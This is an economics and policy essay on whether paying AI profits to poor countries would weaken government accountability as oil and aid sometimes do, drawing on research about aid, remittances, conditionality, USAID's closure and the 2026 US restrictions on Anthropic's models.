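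If taxpayers act because they know about the money, a payer could get much of the effect of taxation by announcing every AI payment, and its amount per person, on local radio. Publicity would do less if they act because they feel the loss of something they earned. The evidence for the first explanation is better, because it comes from real town budgets as well as experiments, but none of the studies compares the two directly. Publicity also does little good where people know about theft but have no safe way to act on it.

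New taxes can provoke mass protests. In 1995 Ghana's government replaced its sales taxes with a value-added tax at short notice, under pressure from the International Monetary Fund. According to ODI, a British research institute, large protests over the tax turned into demands for wider political change, and the long-serving finance minister resigned. There was no comparison group, and many people were already unhappy with the government, so it is hard to say how much the tax contributed. People can also protest to defend a windfall. In January 2012 the government of Nigeria, a country that depended on oil revenue, abolished a fuel subsidy, and the price of gasoline more than doubled overnight. Strikes and protests shut down much of the country for about a week, until the government restored part of the subsidy.

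Applying findings about towns to nations adds further uncertainty. A Brazilian mayor who steals is subject to federal auditors, federal police and a national election court, while a president who received AI transfers might appoint the auditors and command the army. Studies of towns can show that outside money tempts officials and makes voters more forgiving, but not whether it helps a ruler abolish elections. They probably understate the danger for a country with weak courts. But a foreign payment worth half the national budget would be much harder to overlook than a change in a town's grant coefficient, and opposition parties would have strong reason to talk about it.

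AI windfalls could also be far larger than the grants studied in towns. Under the AI 2040 scenario, Malawi's treasury could receive nine times what it now collects in taxes, and no study of towns covers anything close to that. The effect estimated in Brazil must weaken as grants grow, because if each 10 percent increase kept adding 7.3 percentage points to the rate of severe corruption, every town would be severely corrupt after a 74 percent increase.

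Very large grants may do more good than small ones if a government is poor enough. Gadenne discusses work by Stephan Litschig and Kevin Morrison, who found that the same Brazilian grants raised schooling and literacy in the 1980s. Towns then had little other revenue, and the extra grant at a threshold was worth about 2.5 percent of the local economy in rural areas, compared with less than 0.3 percent in Gadenne's period. A town without enough classrooms has an obvious use for the money, and Malawi might also gain a great deal in the early years, even if officials stole a large part of the payment.

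All this evidence covers short periods compared with the decades a country might spend living on AI rents. Weigel studied the effects of a single tax campaign. After crossing the threshold, Gadenne's towns stayed close to it for about five years on average. That is too short for a tax office to lose its skills or for a generation to grow up without ever paying tax. The people in the experiments also already had some idea of what taxes are and what a government owes in return, but their grandchildren might not.

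Loss aversion could make people either more or less demanding. After 20 years of direct payments, people would probably think of the money as theirs, as Nigerians did with cheap gasoline, and taxing it might anger them as much as taxing their wages. But if the foreign payer cut the payments, their rulers could blame the payer. And if the money had always gone to the treasury, people might never come to think of it as theirs.

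Norway's hydropower municipalities have had outside income for much longer than the towns in the other studies, some for about a century. But their residents also pay high national taxes, so even this case doesn't show what happens to people who go without taxes for generations.

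## Foreign aid and the quality of government

In 1999, foreign aid to Malawi equaled 89 percent of its government's spending. If the payments in the AI 2040 scenario went to Malawi's treasury, they would supply about the same share of its revenue, though the sum per person would be far larger. *Foreign Aid, Institutions, and Governance in Sub-Saharan Africa* (Bräutigam and Knack 2004) lists 17 African countries where aid exceeded half of government spending in 1999. In Malawi, Ghana and Zambia, aid had averaged more than 40 percent of government spending for nearly 20 years. Aid is a closer precedent than oil for a treasury transfer because foreigners decide to give it and can stop, as several governments did in 2025.

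### Why aid might make governments worse

The economist Angus Deaton argues in *The Great Escape* (2013) that a government funded by donors has little need for a contract with its own people. He reasons that a country with the right conditions for development can develop without aid, and that where those conditions are missing, aid may help keep in power the people who are holding the country back. Deaton accepts that aid has paid for vaccines and drugs that saved a great many lives. His objection is to aid's political effects, and it follows the theory of the tax bargain, with donors in place of oil companies.

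Moss, Pettersson and van de Walle (2006), in *An Aid-Institutions Paradox?*, reviewed this argument for Africa, where aid may have weakened the institutions that donors hoped to strengthen. They suggested that donors spend more on eradicating diseases, peacekeeping, debt relief and regional or global public goods. Most of these don't add money to the recipient government's budget, but debt relief does, because the government can spend what it would have repaid.

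Bräutigam and Knack describe a second kind of harm, which comes from the way donors deliver aid. A donor study recommended cutting the number of aid projects in one African country from 800 to 300 or 400, but three years later the country had 2,000. Senior officials in Ghana spent as much as 44 weeks a year on donors' supervision visits. In Kenya, an agricultural project hired seven economists away from the civil service by offering $3,000 to $6,000 a month, when the government paid about $250. In Tanzania, 70 percent of donors' money did not appear in the 1996–97 budget, so the budget did not show how much the government had to spend. A single annual payment of AI profits would avoid most of these problems.

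Bräutigam and Knack tested whether aid did harm overall in 32 African countries between 1982 and 1997. They measured corruption, the rule of law and the quality of the bureaucracy on an 18-point index, built from ratings that a commercial service sells to foreign investors. In a simple comparison, a country where aid was 17 percentage points higher as a share of national income did one point worse on this index over the period, but with so few countries the difference could be due to chance.

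The comparison could also mislead if donors respond to changes in the quality of government. Bräutigam and Knack therefore predicted each country's aid from its initial population, income and infant mortality, and from which European country had colonized it, and used only the predicted part. By this method, 12 percentage points of extra aid were enough to lower a country's quality of government by one point, and the result was statistically significant. The estimate is right only if poverty and colonial history affect changes in government solely through aid, which is hard to believe.

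If the whole $480 billion of foreign AI profit went to the world's poorer adults, Malawi would receive $60 per inhabitant, or 11 percent of its income. The 12-point estimate implies that this would lower Malawi's rating by a little under one point out of 18. The estimate is not useful for a payment of $600 per inhabitant, or about 110 percent of income, because aid in the study never averaged more than 53 percent of national income.

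*The curse of aid* (Djankov, Montalvo and Reynal-Querol, 2005) reached the much more alarming conclusion that aid makes recipient countries less democratic. It followed 108 recipients from 1960 to 1999 in five-year periods and also predicted aid from population, income and signs of donors' strategic interest. A country at the 75th percentile of aid, such as Senegal or Bolivia, lost between 0.6 and 1 point on a 10-point democracy index over five years. A country at the 75th percentile of oil revenue lost only 0.02 points. That comparison makes oil look less harmful because few aid recipients have much of it, but aid also looked worse per dollar. Democracy also declined with aid in countries that were more democratic than average at the start.

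Their long-run estimate is too large to believe. It implies that aid averaging 1.9 percent of GDP over the four decades would take a typical recipient from its initial level of democracy to none. By their figures, Mali received about 7 percent, yet it ended the period with an elected government and a free press.

### What changed after the Cold War

Even the early data did not consistently show harm. Arthur Goldsmith's *Foreign Aid and Statehood in Africa* (2001) reports a small positive relationship between aid and measures of democracy and economic freedom. Bräutigam and Knack found a statistically significant harmful effect only before 1990, although their estimates for the two periods were too similar to show that the effect had changed.

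In *Aid is Not Oil*, Bermeo (2016) argues that the effect of aid depends on when it was given. Suppose a democratic donor wants to use a dictator's air base, and he will accept either $20 million in cash or $30 million worth of clinics that he would not otherwise have built. Cash costs the donor less but helps him stay in power, so the donor pays cash if avoiding that is worth less than $10 million to it. When the Cold War ended, most such favors became less valuable and donors cared more about democracy, so Bermeo expects a smaller share of aid after that to be money that rulers could use as they liked.

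She tested this on 129 developing countries between 1973 and 2010. The outcome she measured was a rise of at least 3 points in one year on a 21-point democracy scale, which happened in a little over 4 percent of cases. The table converts her estimates into the effect of doubling aid or oil revenue per person.

| | Odds of a step toward democracy, up to 1990 | Odds of a step toward democracy, 1993–2010 |
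|---|---|---|
| Twice as much aid from democratic donors | 15% lower | 13% higher (could be chance) |
| Twice as much oil revenue | 5% lower (could be chance) | 9% lower |

The pattern for aid remained when Bermeo compared each country only with itself over time, which most studies of oil cannot show for their own findings. She concludes that aid need not prevent democracy, but she does not conclude that aid causes it.

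Aid still seemed to protect dictators who mattered to Washington. Among the five countries that received the most US military aid each year, doubling ordinary aid after the Cold War cut the odds of a step toward democracy by about 73 percent. The exact figure is unreliable, because five countries over 18 years would normally produce only about four such steps. But the result fits what happened in Ethiopia, which received $40 billion of aid between 1991 and 2012. According to *Aid, Accountability, and Institution-Building in Ethiopia*, the money reduced poverty and paid for public institutions that were more efficient but excluded everyone outside the ruling party. Donors and rulers both wanted to reduce poverty, but they disagreed about democracy, and the country made little progress toward it. The donors also had strategic goals in the region.

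Bermeo also reanalyzed earlier studies. Kevin Morrison had claimed that aid and oil both stabilize regimes, but this did not hold for aid after 1991. His measure of aid was also odd, because it included grants to rich countries and left out aid in kind. Bermeo reanalyzed two other studies, one of which had combined aid with remittances, and again found no reliable harm from aid after the Cold War.

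Bermeo could not do the same for *The curse of aid*, because the files needed to repeat its analysis are unavailable. This matters because the paper reports that its result also held for 1989–1999 alone, which contradicts hers. Her account seems more credible, because it doesn't assume that population and income affect democracy only through aid. Instead, she measures aid two years before any change in democracy. This makes it less likely that democracy attracted the aid, but something else could still have driven both.

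### Aid that arrives by accident

The European Union provides a better test because its member states take turns holding the presidency of its Council, in an order set in advance. Carnegie and Marinov (2017), in *Foreign Aid, Human Rights, and Democracy Promotion*, found that developing countries receive considerably more aid when their former colonizer holds the presidency while the EU is drawing up its budget. Mozambique, for instance, should receive more when Portugal holds the presidency during that period. Mozambique's government cannot affect the timing, so the extra aid is close to random.

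The extra money improved human rights and democracy, but the gains faded after the presidency passed to another country. Carnegie and Marinov think the conditions attached to the aid produced the gains. The former colonizer might also use its months in the presidency to press for reform in other ways, in which case the money caused only part of the improvement. The experiment involved an increase in aid from democracies that made demands, so it is a poor guide to the effects of money that comes with no demands or of decades of dependence.

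Jones and Tarp (2016), in *Does foreign aid harm political institutions?*, studied a longer period, 1983 to 2010. They doubted that anyone could find a chance event that would convincingly isolate the effect of aid in general, so they tried several methods. Some compared countries' averages over the whole period, and others followed changes over two, four or six years. Total aid had a small positive effect on a combined index of political institutions. Most of this effect came from "governance aid", which is meant to improve institutions directly, and governance aid helped only when it arrived steadily. Aid for other purposes had no clear effect.

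Donors may simply send steady governance aid to countries where reform is already going well. Jones and Tarp reduce this problem by relating institutions to aid in the previous period, but reforms often take longer than one period. Their result doesn't prove that governance aid works, but it counts against the idea that aid reliably damages institutions.

Broich, Szirmai and Thomsson suspect that both sides have given aid too much attention. In their data on Africa, a country's political history before colonization explains recent changes in its bureaucracy better than aid does.

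### Does aid replace taxes?

Aid could let a government's taxes fall even if the quality of its rule didn't change at once. In 24 of the African countries, Bräutigam and Knack found that each extra percentage point of aid in national income went with a fall of about a third of a point in taxes. Tax revenue in Sudan, one of the 24, supposedly fell from 81 percent of GDP to 7 percent, which accounts for nearly three-quarters of the total decline across the group. The 81 percent figure is almost certainly an error, because no government collects that much in taxes.

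An influential study by Sanjeev Gupta and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund (2003) covered 107 developing countries from 1970 to 2000 and separated grants from loans. Each extra dollar of grants was associated with about 28 cents less domestic revenue, while loans were associated with more. Gupta's team suggested that governments treat grants as free money but know they must raise taxes to repay loans.

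The need to repay loans doesn't fully explain why governments that borrow collect more tax than those that receive grants. The World Bank's cheapest loans traditionally ran for 40 years, with no repayment of principal for the first 10 and a charge of 0.75 percent a year. A minister who borrowed $100 million on those terms owed $750,000 a year for a decade, and a successor would have to repay the principal. Lenders' demands for tax reform may have mattered more than the debt itself. Donors also tend to give grants instead of loans to the poorest countries and those recovering from war, and these countries collect little tax for other reasons.

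Better data then weakened the finding about grants. Oliver Morrissey, Wilson Prichard and Samantha Torrance (2014) reexamined the question using the data set that Prichard and colleagues later used to study democracy, and found no robust evidence that either grants or loans reduce taxes.

A treasury transfer of $60 per inhabitant would cost Malawi $17 to $20 of the $66 per inhabitant it collects in taxes on the older estimates, but might cost it nothing on the newer evidence. But aid and AI money could affect taxes differently. Aid lowers tax receipts partly because donors' staff and imports are exempt. At one point, aid programs in Tanzania paid foreign experts $200 million in untaxed salaries, twice the government's wage bill. AI transfers would not bring in untaxed experts, though they could be so large that governments saw little reason to collect taxes.

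Donors have also pushed governments to tax. Ghana received a great deal of aid, yet its tax revenue rose from 4.8 percent of GDP to 13.2 percent between 1982 and 1999, the largest increase among the 24 countries. The IMF pressed Ghana to adopt the value-added tax that set off the protests of 1995. If aid has not replaced taxes, that may be because donors insisted on taxation, and a payer of AI profits might not care whether the recipient government taxes its citizens.

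### The price of a guarantee

Altincekic and Bearce argue against an aid curse in *Why There Should Be No Political Foreign Aid Curse* (2014). They say rulers find aid harder than oil money to spend on repression or on buying support, because donors earmark it, attach conditions to it and change the amount from year to year. The changing amount is the weakest of these reasons, since oil revenue also varies widely, and Jones and Tarp found that steady governance aid did more good than volatile governance aid.

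Earmarking works only if the government would not have paid for the same thing itself. If it planned to spend $50 million of its own on clinics and a donor pays for them instead, it can move its $50 million to the army. But it cannot free up more than it would have spent itself. If a payer earmarked the whole $600 for new schools, clinics and roads in Malawi, the government could shift at most its $66 of tax money to other uses. Earmarking should therefore limit a ruler's freedom more as the payment grows, if the payer can check where the money goes. Earmarking would also bring back the projects, inspections and poached staff that Bräutigam and Knack complained about.

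Conditions on aid sometimes work too. In 1992 Western donors suspended most aid to Malawi, apart from humanitarian relief, over the repressive rule of Hastings Banda. Churches and workers were already protesting. Banda called a referendum on one-party rule, lost it in 1993, and lost the presidency in the 1994 election. If the money had been a guaranteed AI dividend paid to the treasury, his government would have kept receiving it throughout.

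A guarantee is attractive because it removes the payer's leverage, but that leverage is the main reason to think aid does less harm than oil. If a treasury received AI money by right, with no conditions, its revenue would be much like an oil state's. The reassuring results of Bermeo and of Carnegie and Marinov would then have little relevance, and the statistics on oil would be the better guide.

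Keeping the conditions also has a drawback, because it makes officials answer to the donor. A World Bank study found that ministries in Zambia became passive once they understood that donors meant to set policy. It also found that individual officials had reason not to disagree, because disagreeing would only delay the money. In their survey of the research, *Foreign Aid and Governance*, Bourguignon and Gunning (2016) conclude that aid can improve institutions when conditions succeed, but that its unintended effects are typically negative.

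The effect of aid also depends on who sets the conditions. Brookings' *Aid is not oil*, a summary of Bermeo's research, distinguishes between aid from democracies and aid from authoritarian governments. She found that authoritarian aid does entrench dictators. An AI company is neither kind of government. It has no voters to object when its money props up a dictator, and it might want something from him, such as cheap power for data centers or access to cobalt. During the Cold War, the United States wanted Mobutu Sese Seko of Zaire to help fight communists in Angola, and he received hundreds of millions of dollars of aid a year with little interference in how he spent it.

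## The power of those who pay

Most payers want something in return, as the United States did from Mobutu. How much they get depends on how badly the recipient needs the money, whether it believes the payer would really stop, and whether anyone else would pay instead.

Suppose a government receives 40 a year from a foreign payer, which now demands its vote at the United Nations (UN). A rival would pay the government 25 if the first payer stopped, and the government sees a 50 percent chance that the payer would carry out its threat. Refusing then costs 0.5 × (40 − 25) = 7.5 on average, so the government gives in only if obeying costs it less than that. In general it gives in if

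q × (P − A) > D

P is the payment, A is what others would pay instead, q is the chance that the payer actually stops paying, and D is what it costs the government to obey. Without the rival, the payer could get the government to do anything that costs it up to 20. If the rival would pay the full 40, even a threat that is sure to be carried out gets the payer nothing. The size of the budget matters too, because losing 15 is a nuisance for a government that spends 600 and an emergency for one that spends 60.

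### Aid for votes

Ten of the fifteen seats on the UN Security Council rotate among countries that serve for two years, which makes the votes of some small states briefly valuable. *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker, 2006) compares the US aid each developing country received during its terms with the aid it received at other times. Aid rose by 59 percent on average while a country had a seat, or about $16 million a year for a typical member. In years when the council was often in the news, the increase was about $45 million. Aid went up when a country joined and fell back when it left. A country's needs don't usually rise for exactly two years, so the seat is the most likely explanation.

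Security Council members can also lose aid because of how they vote. In 1990 Yemen voted against authorizing war with Iraq. An American diplomat told Yemen's ambassador that it would be the most expensive vote he ever cast, and within days the United States canceled $70 million of aid.

Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and James Vreeland found similar favors at institutions where the United States has a lot of influence. In *Development aid and international politics* (2009), they report that temporary council members received more World Bank projects, though not larger loans. In *Politics and IMF Conditionality* (2015), they examined 314 loan programs of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and found that council members faced about 30 percent fewer conditions than other borrowers.

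These studies show that members get better terms, but not that the terms change their votes. In *Does US aid buy UN General Assembly votes?* (2008), Dreher, Peter Nunnenkamp and Rainer Thiele analyzed data on 143 countries. Countries that received more US aid voted with the United States more often, and the link was strongest for grants and for general budget support, which governments can spend as they choose. AI money transferred to a treasury without earmarks would be the same kind of payment.

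The people of the favored countries don't seem to gain. According to *The Pernicious Consequences of UN Security Council Membership* (2010), by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith, the economies of elected members shrank by 3.5 percent relative to those of comparable countries over the two-year term and the two years after it. These members also became less democratic and restricted the press more. The damage was greatest in countries that were not democracies. Winning a seat isn't random, so some of the difference could reflect which countries run for one.

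### Conditions that donors don't enforce

Donors are much worse at getting governments to reform. The economist Paul Collier wrote that Kenya's government sold the same agricultural reform to the World Bank four times in fifteen years and reversed it each time after receiving the money. In *Why conditional aid does not work and what can be done about it?* (2003), Jakob Svensson found that the World Bank paid out its reform loans at about the same rate whether or not governments made the promised reforms.

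Svensson blames this partly on how donors budget. Once an agency has set money aside for a country, its staff can't easily spend it elsewhere, and they look unsuccessful if they don't spend it at all. Donors also care about the people who would suffer if the money stopped, and rulers know this. In Africa, some governments' influence with powerful countries weakened enforcement further. Randall Stone (2004), in *The Political Economy of IMF Lending in Africa*, found that the IMF often suspended loans when governments broke their promises, but resumed them sooner for those with influence with the United States, Britain or France.

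Rival payers weaken conditions further. Diego Hernandez found in *Are "New" Donors Challenging World Bank Conditionality?* (2017) that the World Bank attached fewer conditions to loans for African countries that received more Chinese aid.

Diplomatic votes are easier to buy than reforms. A vote takes place on a known day, everyone can see it, and it rarely threatens the ruler at home. An honest tax office takes years to build, and the ruler can quietly undo it. He might also lose the support of people who benefit from a dishonest one. In the formula, D is small for a vote and large for a reform. A payer of AI profits would therefore find it easier to buy diplomatic support, or mining rights, than accountable government.

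Some of the reasons for weak enforcement would not apply to an AI company. An aid official has to explain unspent money, but a company that stopped paying would keep the money, so its threats would be more believable than a donor's. Svensson's remedy was to make recipients compete for a common pool, so that whatever a donor withholds from one country goes to another. A global AI fund that worked this way would be much better at enforcing conditions, good or bad.

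### The Compact states

The Marshall Islands, Micronesia and Palau, three independent Pacific countries, have exchanged military rights for money since the 1980s and 1990s. Under their Compacts of Free Association, the United States is responsible for their defense and can keep other countries' armed forces out of their territory. Their citizens can live and work in the United States without visas. In 2024 Congress approved $7.1 billion for the next 20 years, including $3.3 billion for Micronesia, $2.3 billion for the Marshall Islands and $889 million for Palau. The Marshall Islands' share, part of which goes into trust funds, comes to about $2,700 a year for each of the country's roughly 42,000 people. The US Government Accountability Office found that in 2016 Compact grants paid for about a third of government spending in Micronesia and a quarter in the Marshall Islands.

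In December 2017, the General Assembly voted 128 to 9 to reject President Trump's recognition of Jerusalem as Israel's capital, with all three Compact states among the nine. Trump had threatened to cut aid to countries that voted for the resolution. Egypt, Jordan and other large recipients voted for it anyway, and the United States kept funding them because it needed them for other reasons. Even the Compact states don't always vote with the United States. None of them did in 2023, when only Israel joined it in voting against a resolution condemning the US embargo of Cuba.

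Money is only one possible reason for their support. Many islanders have relatives in the United States, and many have served in its army. The Marshallese also regard part of the money as owed to them, because the United States tested 67 nuclear weapons on their islands.

The Compact states have leverage of their own. The US Army tests missiles at Kwajalein Atoll in the Marshall Islands, and China wants more influence in the region. When earlier funding for the Marshall Islands and Micronesia expired in 2023, Congress took more than five months to approve new money. During the delay, Palau's president, Surangel Whipps, wrote to a US senator that China had offered to fill every hotel room in his country and to pay $20 million a year for two acres of land. In 2017, China had stopped travel agencies from selling package tours to Palau because it recognizes Taiwan. Chinese visitors had recently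 made up about half of Palau's tourists, but Palau kept its ties with Taiwan.

Small states can sell other favors, as Nauru does when it holds asylum seekers for Australia. In December 2025, Palau agreed to accept up to 75 migrants whom the United States wanted to deport to a third country, and received $7.5 million.

### Greenland

Greenland governs itself within the Kingdom of Denmark. Its government gets around half of its revenue from a Danish block grant of more than 4 billion kroner a year, which is over $600 million, or about $11,000 for each of Greenland's roughly 57,000 people. Danish law sets the amount, so ministers in Copenhagen can't simply withhold it in a dispute. The grant still has a large influence on Greenland's politics, even without threats from Denmark. In a January 2025 poll by Verian, 56 percent of Greenlanders said they would vote for independence, but 45 percent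 opposed it if it would lower their standard of living.

By then the United States was trying to acquire the island. In January 2025, Trump refused to rule out military or economic force, although 85 percent of Greenlanders in the same poll did not want to join the United States. A year later, Reuters reported that US officials had discussed offering Greenlanders between $10,000 and $100,000 each to secede from Denmark. Paying everyone $100,000 would have cost about $5.7 billion, or roughly nine years of the Danish grant, while $10,000 each would have been less than one year of it.

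In January 2026, Trump also announced tariffs on eight European countries that opposed him, then dropped them days later, after talks with the head of NATO. Greenland's prime minister, Jens-Frederik Nielsen, had said that if his country had to choose, it would choose Denmark.

American interest improved Greenland's bargaining position with Denmark, which was already paying it. In September 2025 Denmark promised another 1.6 billion kroner over four years for projects including a port and an airport. Greenland had something that both Denmark and the United States wanted, which would not be true of most countries receiving AI money. Greenland also shows that dependence on outside income need not prevent democracy, since its voters changed their government in a free election in March 2025.

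### The closure of USAID

Recipients of US aid could do nothing to avoid the 2025 cuts, because the new administration did not ask them for anything. Trump froze foreign aid on his first day in office. By March his administration had canceled 83 percent of US Agency for International Development (USAID) programs, and on July 1 the State Department took over the rest.

The World Health Organization surveyed its offices in 108 countries that spring, and about 70 percent reported disruptions to health services. Liberia was among the most exposed. US aid equaled about 2.6 percent of its national income and, according to the Associated Press, had paid for almost half of its health budget. Clinics ran short of medicines, and health workers lost their jobs.

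Governments with other revenue could replace part of the money. Nigeria's parliament added $200 million to the health budget within weeks, and Ghana's president told his finance minister to find the $156 million that Ghana stood to lose. A government that had let its tax office decay while living on AI rents would find this much harder.

Cavalcanti and colleagues (2025) projected in *The Lancet* that the cuts to USAID could cause more than 14 million additional deaths by 2030, including 4.5 million among children under five. They based this on the relationship between USAID spending and mortality in earlier years and assumed that the cuts would last. The toll would be lower if other governments replaced some of the funding or if the earlier relationship was partly a coincidence.

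In October 2025 *Asterisk* magazine held a panel on sharing AI's wealth. The journalist Kelsey Piper said the end of USAID had made her terrified of any plan that leaves most people reliant on an ongoing transfer, because whoever provides it could decide to stop. Caitlin Tulloch, research director at the charity GiveDirectly, replied that ending foreign aid is fairly hard, particularly for a government that follows the rules. She expected US aid to shrink a great deal but survive, because both parties support it. She thought the danger would be greater if companies owned the wealth, and said that cuts become slower and more painful when more people are involved in the decision.

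Events in Washington partly support her. When Trump asked Congress in 2025 to cancel foreign aid it had already approved, senators removed a $400 million cut to the main HIV program. But Congress canceled about $8 billion of other foreign aid, and in September the Supreme Court let the administration withhold another $4 billion. Most of the programs had already closed by then. Still, Congress slowed some of the cuts, whereas a company board could have stopped all the funding at one meeting.

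Much larger payments would also be a more tempting target. Under the AI 2040 scenario, payments to foreigners would be over a hundred times what USAID spent in a year. Voters would notice them, unlike most of USAID's programs.

### Control over the AI itself

The same country, and perhaps the same company, might control both the payments and the AI that a recipient depends on. Anton Leicht, an AI policy researcher, considers dependence on foreign AI in his 2026 essay *Beware the Permanent Periphery*. He argues that the 193 countries without a leading AI developer have more to fear than American workers do. People in those countries have no vote over the AI companies and no share of the taxes the companies pay, yet AI can still hurt their exporters and help criminals attack them.

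Leicht assumes that AI progress continues, that American developers collect most of the gains, and that a lead of a few months matters. The last assumption is plausible in hacking or financial trading, where the stronger model wins, but much less so in teaching or routine medicine. He expects US companies and officials to restrict foreign access to the models because they worry about misuse, copying by rivals and a shortage of computing power.

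Leicht's main example is Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at finding software flaws that in April 2026 the company gave it only to selected organizations. He writes that the first list included nobody outside the United States. When Anthropic wanted to extend access to 120 companies, the White House objected, as The Star reported in *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). One reported reason was a lack of computing power, which Anthropic denied, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

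On June 12 the government went much further. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes an order to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from Mythos 5 and a more widely available model, Fable 5. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, the company disabled both models for all customers that night. An official told Axios for its *Scoop* (2026) that the government acted after another company claimed to have bypassed Mythos's safeguards. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and said the weaknesses it had seen were minor.

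Two weeks later, the US government let about 100 organizations use Mythos 5 again, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026). It lifted the remaining controls on June 30, as Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. But the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again, according to Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

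Leicht also writes that an executive order gave the US government exclusive access to new models for up to 30 days before release. This claim is too strong, because ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reports that developers can choose whether to take part in the vetting.

The order showed that Washington could cut off foreigners within hours, against the wishes of the company serving them, although it wasn't an attempt to extract anything from foreign governments. An AI company can therefore keep its promises to a recipient country only if its home government allows it. The shutdown also hurt the United States, because American customers, including the National Security Agency, lost access too, and that probably helped to keep it short. If companies learn to identify foreign users reliably, a government could keep a future ban in place for longer with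 less harm to its own citizens.

In the earlier example of a government that collects 20 in taxes and receives 40 from abroad, a payer that stops its payments removes 67 percent of the budget. If businesses and the tax office also depend on the payer's AI, and losing it halves tax receipts, the payer can remove 83 percent by cutting off both. The government would then have to cope with the crisis without the software its officials use every day.

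GovAI warns that a leading state could create this kind of leverage deliberately by restricting technology that companies would otherwise have sold abroad, then offering to relax the restrictions in return for concessions. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) compares sharing AI benefits to rivalry through foreign aid, but notes that middle-sized powers supply much less AI than aid. A recipient that quarreled with the United States might therefore have only China as an alternative supplier.

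Models that anyone can download would weaken this power. A government that runs a copy on its own computers can keep using it whatever the developer does, though it would still need chips. Nextgov reported in July that Chinese open models were beginning to match leading American ones in cybersecurity. Leicht thinks that such models will fall behind as computing costs rise and that Chinese companies may stop releasing them. Using the power also encourages others to escape it. Reiners (2026) writes in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* that the June shutoff made Europe want its own AI more, a response that was not open to Malawi.

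Leicht advises countries to become useful to the Americans. A country could provide land, electricity or money for US-owned data centers in exchange for guaranteed access to the models they run. He argues that the United States would find it hard to break such a deal because it would lose computing power it had already paid for. The missile range at Kwajalein gives the Marshall Islands similar protection. In *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding*, Caffarra (2026) attacks Leicht's later version of this plan, arguing that it would let American AI companies further capture Europe's industry.

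Leicht admits that his plan requires deep technological dependence and geopolitical submission. He wrote it mainly for countries such as Germany and Japan, and says that poorer ones usually lack strategically vital assets. The states most likely to live on AI rents therefore have the least to offer in such a bargain.

### What payers need in return

Payers may still have a strong reason to keep paying. An AI accident or an engineered disease could spread from any country, so the leading states have an interest in safety rules that everyone follows. A country with little AI industry gains less from following them and might ignore them. GovAI suggests making a share of AI's benefits conditional on joining such agreements, much as the US "Atoms for Peace" program offered civilian nuclear technology in the 1950s. If the payer stopped paying, the recipient would lose its reason to follow the rules.

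Payments could also slow a dangerous race to develop the most powerful AI. Suppose a country would gain 100 from winning, sees a 10 percent chance of doing so, and would have to spend 6 to compete. Racing is worth 4 to it on average, so a guaranteed share worth 5 would persuade it to stay out. But the guarantee has to be believable, because a country that gives up its own program and then loses the payments ends up with neither. GovAI warns that sharing the technology itself could narrow the gap between competitors and make racing more attractive. Cash largely avoids this problem unless the recipient spends it on AI.

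Payers also need allies. The United States can't keep advanced chips from China without help from the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which make essential equipment or parts. Those governments can bargain hard over AI profits. Malawi has less to bargain with. It could offer a UN vote and compliance with safety rules, but it has no chip industry and little prospect of building advanced AI. Paying countries mainly for the harm they could do might also lead a government to start a risky AI program so that it would be paid to stop.

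A payer might also want poor countries to be stable, whether to limit migration and war or to keep its customers solvent. It would then have a reason to pay steadily, whether or not the recipients were democracies. A dictator who keeps order and supports the payer's safety rules could be as useful as an elected government, and might be easier to deal with.

The payer's needs can also change faster than a recipient can adjust. The United States cut off most aid to Mobutu's government in the early 1990s, once the Cold War was over. A country that gained a decisive lead in AI might likewise no longer need the cooperation it had been paying for.

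## Money paid to people instead of governments

A payer that doesn't want to finance a dictator can send the money to his citizens instead. Households already receive foreign income as remittances from migrants, which in the late 2010s were more than three times as large as official aid from rich countries. Between 2010 and 2018 remittances averaged 35 percent of GDP in Tajikistan, 25 percent in Haiti and 12 percent in The Gambia. Evidence on the effects of such payments also comes from places that pay residents a regular dividend, and from experiments that gave cash to people chosen by lottery.

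### Do remittances help dictators?

A family with a son working abroad can pay for a private clinic when the public one runs out of medicine. Ahmed (2012), in *The Perils of Unearned Foreign Income*, argues that autocrats exploit this by spending less on services such families can buy and using the savings to reward their supporters. In data on 97 countries from 1975 to 2004, more aid and remittances made autocratic governments less likely to lose power or face major unrest.

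Because the study combines aid with remittances, it can't show whether remittances alone protect a dictator. A year later, Ahmed's *Remittances Deteriorate Governance* separated the two with a natural experiment. When oil prices rise, the Gulf states hire more workers from poorer Muslim countries, especially nearby ones, and those workers send more money home. Remittances averaged 17.7 percent of GDP in Jordan, which is 765 miles from Mecca, and 3 percent in Bangladesh, which is more than 3,000 miles away.

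Ahmed used the oil price and the distance to Mecca to predict remittances in a sample of 57 poor countries between 1984 and 2004. An increase of one standard deviation in remittances raised corruption by 1.5 points on a 6-point scale, roughly the difference between Costa Rica and Niger. But expensive oil also brings countries like Jordan more Gulf aid, trade and investment. Ahmed controls for aid and trade, but probably not for every such link. Only four of the Muslim countries in the comparison lie within 1,000 miles of Mecca, and three of them (Lebanon, Sudan and Djibouti) had civil wars during those years.

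Abdih, Chami and colleagues (2010), in *Remittances and Institutions*, explain the link to corruption with a formal model. Residents earn *y* and receive *R* from abroad. The government taxes their earnings at rate *t* but does not tax *R*. It steals part of the revenue and spends the rest on services, which residents can also buy privately. If β measures how much the government cares about its own wealth compared with its people's welfare, then

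stolen = β(y + R)

public services = (t − β)y − βR

Suppose *y* is 100, the tax rate is 20 percent and β is 0.1. The government collects 20, steals 10 and spends 10 on services. If residents then receive 40 from abroad, the government steals 14 and spends only 6, because residents can make up the difference themselves.

In the model, however, the amount of theft is the same if the 40 goes to the government instead, as long as residents still buy some of the services privately.

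| Foreign money | Stolen | Public services | Residents' after-tax income plus public services |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 90 |
| 40 to residents | 14 | 6 | 126 |
| 40 to the treasury | 14 | 46 | 126 |

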